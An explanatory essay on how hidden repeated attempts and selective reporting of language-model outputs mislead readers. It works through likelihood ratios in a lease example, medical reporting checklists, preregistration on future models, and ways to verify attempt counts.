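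With only 19 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its design also made an effect harder to detect, because half the participants read twenty answers to the same question before they saw the screen with a single answer.

People in the interviews drew opposite conclusions from seeing differing answers, which suggests another reason. One participant took differing answers to a logic puzzle as a sign that the AI "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the variety showed that the AI was "really knowledgeable", whether or not all of its facts were true. A third trusted varied advice on work-life balance more because they always found something in it to approve of. Reactions like these could cancel out in an average trust score. They may also be reasonable for some questions, since ten different tips on work-life balance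 can all be good, unlike ten different answers to a logic puzzle with one solution.

Agreement impressed people more uniformly. One participant in the same study said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." In Lee and colleagues' experiment, someone said they were confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages", although Germany was the wrong answer. A blind participant who read the digest of image descriptions felt "pretty secure" about whatever all the models agreed on. Agreement can be good evidence, but none of these readers could know how often the models agreed on a mistake.

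People who rerun prompts themselves seem to reason the same way. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then had them revisit the questions with follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again." Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for the rise was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

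They may also stop comparing early. Before designing *RELIC*, a tool that compares samples automatically, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people check facts by generating several texts from GPT-3. Nobody generated more than five samples per question. One participant would trust the model if the first three agreed, and said that comparing more than three was too much to manage, even though three might not be enough. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 80% of samples, the first three will all contain it about half the time. The participants also differed in how much disagreement they tolerated. One accepted a claim if more samples supported it than contradicted it, while another rejected any claim that a sample contradicted.

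Choosing the most common answer would have failed on the logic puzzle that Swoopes and colleagues used. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, the other two are the youngest in theirs, and the question is which of the three has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa. The researchers print an example set of ten GPT-4 answers, and eight of them open by naming Keira. Five of those eight then explain that Keira's brother must be younger than she is, so a participant who read past the first sentence could have caught the mistake.

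## What to disclose about attempts and selection

To correct for hidden attempts, a reader must first think of them and then get facts that only the sender has. The lease calculation shows which facts the reader needs.

### What a reader needs to know

The landlord can't work out the likelihood ratio of a forwarded yes without knowing both how many answers the tenant was willing to draw and how the tenant chose among them. In the earlier example, a yes from five samples had a ratio of 1.20 under one selection rule and about 135 under another.

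Knowing what the discarded answers said is even better. The next table again assumes 80% yes answers for an invalid clause and 30% for a valid one.

| Yeses among five answers | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the clause is invalid, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 14 | 94% |
| 5 | 135 | 99% |

A tenant in any of these positions has a yes to forward. Once the landlord has the full tally, the tenant's reason for picking that yes doesn't matter, because the landlord no longer has to guess at hidden answers. The larger ratios are too high if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The tenant should also attach the answers themselves, because a tally leaves out their reasons. If one of the noes cites a law that the yeses don't mention, the landlord would want to read it.

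The landlord also needs the exact prompt, because the 80% and 30% rates are for a neutral question. With the leading question from the earlier example, the model answered yes 95% of the time for an invalid clause and 85% of the time for a valid one. Five yeses out of five are then only 1.7 times as likely for an invalid clause as for a valid one. The model's version and settings matter for the same reason, as does whether each question was asked in a new chat.

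A person can also run several batches of attempts and report only the best tally. The model answers yes at least four times out of five 74% of the time if the clause is invalid and 3% of the time if it is valid, a ratio of 24. If the tenant secretly runs ten batches of five and forwards the best, those chances rise to almost 100% and 27%, and the ratio drops to 3.7. The tenant can avoid suspicion of this by announcing the question and the number of attempts before starting, or by reporting every attempt made in any chat.

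### Four model disclosures

These lines apply the list to four earlier examples, with invented figures:

- A chat screenshot: "[Model, date, default settings.] I asked this question five times, each in a new chat, and made no other attempts. Two answers said yes and three said no. This is the clearer yes. The question and all five answers are attached."
- A demonstration: "We tried 20 trips and chose Lisbon because it went well. We recorded it 12 times, and the agent completed the booking in 7. Our prompt reminds it to book the child's seat. We cut four minutes in which it searched the wrong dates. It completed 11 of the other 19 trips, with one attempt at each."
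- An agent's result: "All 14 tests pass. This is the fourth version, out of a maximum of ten. The first three failed 3, 1 and 1 tests. The agent saw the error messages and did not change the tests. Six further tests, held back until the end, also pass."
- A benchmark score: "61% on 500 tasks, with one attempt per task. This is the average of five full runs, which ranged from 59% to 63%. We chose the prompt from eight, using separate practice tasks. We tested three versions of the model, and this is the one on sale. We ran 20 benchmarks and list all the results in the appendix."

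The demonstration needs a long disclosure because the developer made so many choices. For a yes-or-no question, "2 of 5 said yes" fits in a caption and gives most of the information a longer disclosure would, if the question was neutral and there were no other attempts.

### What medical checklists require

Medical researchers have written several checklists to improve reporting in studies that test language models. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a review of 137 studies of chatbot health advice from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% of the studies gave basic details such as the number of chat sessions or prompts. In their checklist, CHART, Huo and colleagues ask researchers to report all of the chatbot's outputs.

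*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit about repeated attempts. Researchers following its checklist, MI-CLEAR-LLM, report how many times they submitted each query, how they combined the answers and why, and how consistent the answers were. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of research but addresses randomness only in general terms.

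| Checklist | Number of attempts | How researchers combined several answers | All outputs | History of the prompt | Plan made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025 version) | Yes | Yes, with reasons | No | Number of rounds and interim versions | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | No | How researchers designed and selected it | Only for studies in healthcare settings, which may state that they had none |
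| CHART | As part of the sample size | Not explicitly | Yes | How it evolved | Yes, a protocol |

A study could satisfy one of these lists and still leave out something a reader needs. Together, MI-CLEAR-LLM's count, CHART's outputs and a dated protocol would cover nearly everything in the lease calculation.

The checklists cover only reporting, so a study can follow them and still score generously. One study that Park and colleagues quote as a reporting example asked models for three possible diagnoses, repeated the request five times, and counted a case as correct if the true diagnosis appeared in any of the five answers. That allows up to fifteen guesses. If each set of three had an independent 30% chance of including the right diagnosis, the model would score 83%. Another study they quote put each exam question to ChatGPT in three sessions, using the first for the main result and the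 other two to measure consistency. Both studies disclosed their rule, so a reader can tell that the first measured what the models can do in five tries, while the second's main result shows what a user gets in one.

Park and colleagues also want researchers to report the exact wording of their prompts. In one radiology study, asking a model to "calculate" instead of "determine" a category for liver findings changed its outputs substantially. Park and colleagues encourage researchers to describe prompts that failed, mainly so that others don't waste time on them. Listing these prompts would also show how many the researchers tried before choosing one.

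Newer checklists also cover these points. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) includes control of randomness. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, suggests reporting multiple runs, random seeds or summary statistics. A seed is a number that makes a program's random draws repeatable, so reporting it lets others reproduce a result but doesn't show how many seeds the researchers tried.

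A paper should report repeated runs even if it used a low temperature. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* describes tests in which eight models combined cause-and-effect diagrams. Results varied even with the temperature at its minimum and the prompt fixed, and in some cases randomness accounted for up to 96% of the variation. An analysis that ignored the repeats would have wrongly attributed some of that variation to the prompt.

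Benchmark organisers can enforce more than a journal can. ARC Prize publishes scores from both its setups, and the organisers of the Erdős test chose the 68 conjectures before any model tried them. The Chatbot Arena could similarly publish every private result, as Singh and colleagues proposed.

### Do researchers comply?

Most medical studies of large language models up to 2024 didn't report the number of attempts. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, examined 159 studies from leading journals and found that 84.3% gave no number. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, examined 246 radiology studies and found that 77.2% gave none. Chong Hyun Suh worked on both reviews and co-wrote the MI-CLEAR-LLM reporting checklist, but anyone can fairly easily confirm that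 a number is missing.

Neither review shows whether checklists help. The first covers only studies published before MI-CLEAR-LLM. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after the publication of TRIPOD-LLM in July 2024. The share that stated the number of attempts fell from 27.4% to 18.0%, but the drop could be due to chance. The later group also covers only about five months, so many of its researchers would have finished their experiments before the checklist came out.

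Some studies from 2026 state the number of attempts much more clearly. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* put 44 questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to five chatbots once each, and says the results should be treated as a snapshot. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* also used one attempt per question, because a member of the public would probably read the first answer. *Large Language Models in German Continuing Medical Education Assessments* is a study plan that specifies three runs of every combination of model, article and file format.

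*Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots for cancer patients and their carers. None gave its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models, though these examples don't establish a trend.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A checklist relies on researchers to report their failed prompts honestly. Preregistration is meant to reduce that reliance by having researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan with a registry before collecting data, so that they can't adjust the plan to suit the results. This protection is weak for language models because a researcher can query the model at any time, and so could try fifty prompts in private and then preregister the one that worked.

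Thomas and colleagues propose to close this gap by running the study on a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher works out the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, then files them with a rule for which future models qualify. The result comes from the first qualifying model released after that.

The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could find a reason to reject an inconvenient model. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also state what happens if a model gives too many unusable answers or a company releases a new family.

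They tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find:

- In the first, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI-written ones should be zero. A result of 3% or more counted as a successful hack.
- In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had asked these people to change their diet, and the second day was lower about half the time. A hack meant that a model picked the second day at least 53% of the time, as if a diet programme had worked.

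The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used prompts that pushed towards the false result, for example by calling the diet programme promising. Others changed the randomness settings, added worked examples or presented ten items at once. For each configuration that produced the false result with one model, the researchers checked whether it also did so with the next model to come out.

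| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The researchers preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, after fourteen of the models had come out. The first eligible release after that was Grok 4.20, on 31 March. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT-5.4. Six of them failed on Grok 4.20, while the seventh, a food-diary prompt at a high temperature, still worked.

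In the results tables, 15 of the 18 models with usable results on the food diaries had at least one configuration that reached 53%. A researcher free to pick any of the eleven configurations could therefore have reported a false effect for 83% of the models, while one who had committed to a hack from the previous model would have got a false effect 27% of the time. Even if every real effect showed up, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 with free choice and 3.7 with the commitment.

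That improvement is real, but many of the hacks were probably noise. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 in 31% of cases. Only two of the 44 hacks reached the 59 or so that a conventional significance test would require. A configuration that produced a hack on one model was also only slightly more likely than average to produce one on the next. Across all models, 24% of the usable food-diary results counted as hacks, compared with 27% of those that followed a hack on the previous model.

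The peer reviews provide better evidence that a prompt can have a lasting influence. On that task, 26% of the results that followed a hack counted as hacks themselves, compared with 12% of all results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it judged ten at a time, and none when it judged them one at a time. The protocol can't stop a prompt that also misleads the next model.

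A researcher might try to pick a more durable hack. Thomas and colleagues simulated one researcher who chose the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, and another who chose the configuration that had worked most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of the hacks, and at least half when they considered each company's models separately, though some of those groups were small.

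The researchers also checked whether the protocol preserved real effects, since one that never found an effect would stop every hack. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model confirmed these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

Someone who preregistered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of only about 10 days for the next eligible release, and 14.5 on average. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan wouldn't help much, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still allowed at least one hack.

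Frequent model releases create another way to cheat. If a false effect has an independent 27% chance of carrying over to each new release, a researcher who files a new plan for each of four successive releases has a 72% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Thomas and colleagues discuss the similar problem of a researcher privately filing many plans at once. They point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and that OSF, another registry, makes plans public after a delay. Kosch and Feger want registries to store prompts and exact model versions too, which would make repeated filings easier to spot.

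The test covered four companies and two tasks, each with 100 items and two possible labels. It doesn't show how well the protocol would work for open-ended answers or for analyses that estimate effect sizes. The protocol also wouldn't help a tenant who needs an answer about a lease this week.

### Would people disclose without a rule?

An argument from economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out in 1981, suggests that disclosure rules might be unnecessary. Good restaurants follow the same reasoning when they post their hygiene grades, and it can apply to disclosing attempts too.

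Suppose that tenants stop at the first yes, give up after five tries, and can prove which try produced the yes. If no one discloses the number of tries, the landlord puts the chance that the clause is invalid at 55%. A tenant who got a yes on the first try can raise this to 73% by proving it, so they disclose it. The landlord then knows that a silent tenant needed at least two tries and lowers the estimate for silent tenants, which gives those who needed exactly two a reason to disclose as well.

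| Tenants who still say nothing | Landlord's estimate after silence | Best-placed silent tenant | Estimate if that tenant proves the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 55% | Yes on attempt 1 | 73% |
| Attempts 2 to 5 | 27% | Yes on attempt 2 | 43% |
| Attempts 3 to 5 | 11% | Yes on attempt 3 | 18% |
| Attempts 4 and 5 | 4% | Yes on attempt 4 | 6% |
| Attempt 5 only | 2% | Yes on attempt 5 | 2% |

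By the end, every tenant has a reason to disclose how many tries they needed, except those who needed all five, so the landlord can identify those tenants by their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

The process doesn't start if the landlord never thinks of other attempts. Such a landlord takes every yes for a first answer and puts the chance at 73%, so even a tenant who did get a yes on the first attempt gains nothing by proving it. A few readers like this can be enough to stop the process partway. Suppose a tenant with a yes on the third attempt doesn't know which kind of landlord will read the message. If the tenant proves the number, the landlord's estimate is 18%. If the tenant leaves it out, an unsuspecting landlord's estimate is 73%, and the estimate of one who assumes the worst is 2%. Leaving it out is then better on average if more than about 23% of landlords are unsuspecting.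 In Enke's experiment, about that share of participants ignored the missing numbers completely.

Unravelling also requires proof. Anyone can type "first try" under a screenshot, and if every tenant does, the landlord learns nothing from it. A landlord who allows for five tries then goes back to an estimate of 55%. Honest tenants lose most from this, because they have no way to stand out. Some senders don't know how many answers were generated, such as a tenant whose app picked the best of sixteen without disclosing it.

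OpenAI voluntarily listed the number of tries behind each GPT-2 sample, but the radiology studies suggest that people mention attempts mainly when it makes their work look better. Of the 56 studies that gave a number, 51 had repeated their queries, which reviewers regard as careful practice, and only five reported a single attempt. Many of the 190 studies that gave no number probably used a single attempt too, but a reader can't tell them apart from any that used several and kept the best answers.

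### How to check a count

A reader who has the exact prompt can often avoid the problem by running it again. The landlord could ask the tenant's question in ten new chats and count how often each answer appears. The tenant can't choose which of those answers the landlord sees, so it no longer matters much how many times the tenant tried. The landlord still has to judge whether the question is worded neutrally.

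This check works less well if the model has changed. Park and colleagues point out that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could have been running any of three versions, with no notice to the user. The tenant's answer may also have depended on a private document or on the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. Long agent runs are also expensive to repeat. One attempt at an Erdős conjecture had a budget of $300, so few readers could afford even a handful.

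The company that runs the chatbot handles every request on its servers, so it could let the tenant export a record of every time the account asked the question. A digital signature would let the landlord confirm that nobody had altered the record. Shared links could also include the answers that the user discarded by regenerating or editing, so that the landlord could read the ones that said no.

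Either record gives only a minimum number of attempts. The tenant could use a second account, a friend's phone or a rival chatbot, and no company can count attempts made with an open model on someone's own computer. To catch reworded questions, the company would have to search the tenant's other chats for similar questions, which is far more intrusive than counting clicks on a button.

An attempt counter on its own could mislead. Suppose a screenshot is marked "attempt 5". If the landlord assumes that the first four answers were noes, they would put the chance that the clause is invalid at 2%. But the tenant may have regenerated four yeses because they were too long, and five yeses out of five would put the chance at 99%. A counter is therefore much more useful with the earlier answers, or at least a tally of the yeses and noes.

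Full records raise privacy problems. The discarded branches of the tenant's chat might mention a neighbour's name, an illness or a plan to move out. A tally would reveal less, but someone would have to sort the answers into yeses and noes, and the landlord would have to trust that person. The tenant could instead show the full record only to a mediator.

Even careful researchers delete records for good reasons. In the study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, the researchers saved each answer and then deleted it from the chat history so that it wouldn't influence the next one. An outsider looking at the account afterwards couldn't tell whether the researchers had asked each question only once. The model provider's logs could settle this if the provider kept deleted chats, but keeping them would conflict with the reason many people delete them.

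For research and benchmarks, the scaffold can easily record every run automatically. Journals could require the logs, as Luo and colleagues recommend for research by AI systems, and check a random sample of them. Researchers could still leave out a run before submitting the logs, but that would be falsifying a record, which is a clearer offence than failing to mention an unsuccessful prompt.

### When a count adds nothing

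Counting attempts is pointless when a reader only wants to enjoy a poem or other creative work, or to rely on a theorem whose proof a computer has checked. Requiring a count in these cases would waste people's time and might teach readers to ignore the notices that matter.

The number of attempts is useful to know again when a company shows the poem or the proof to sell its model, because customers will expect similar quality from one request.
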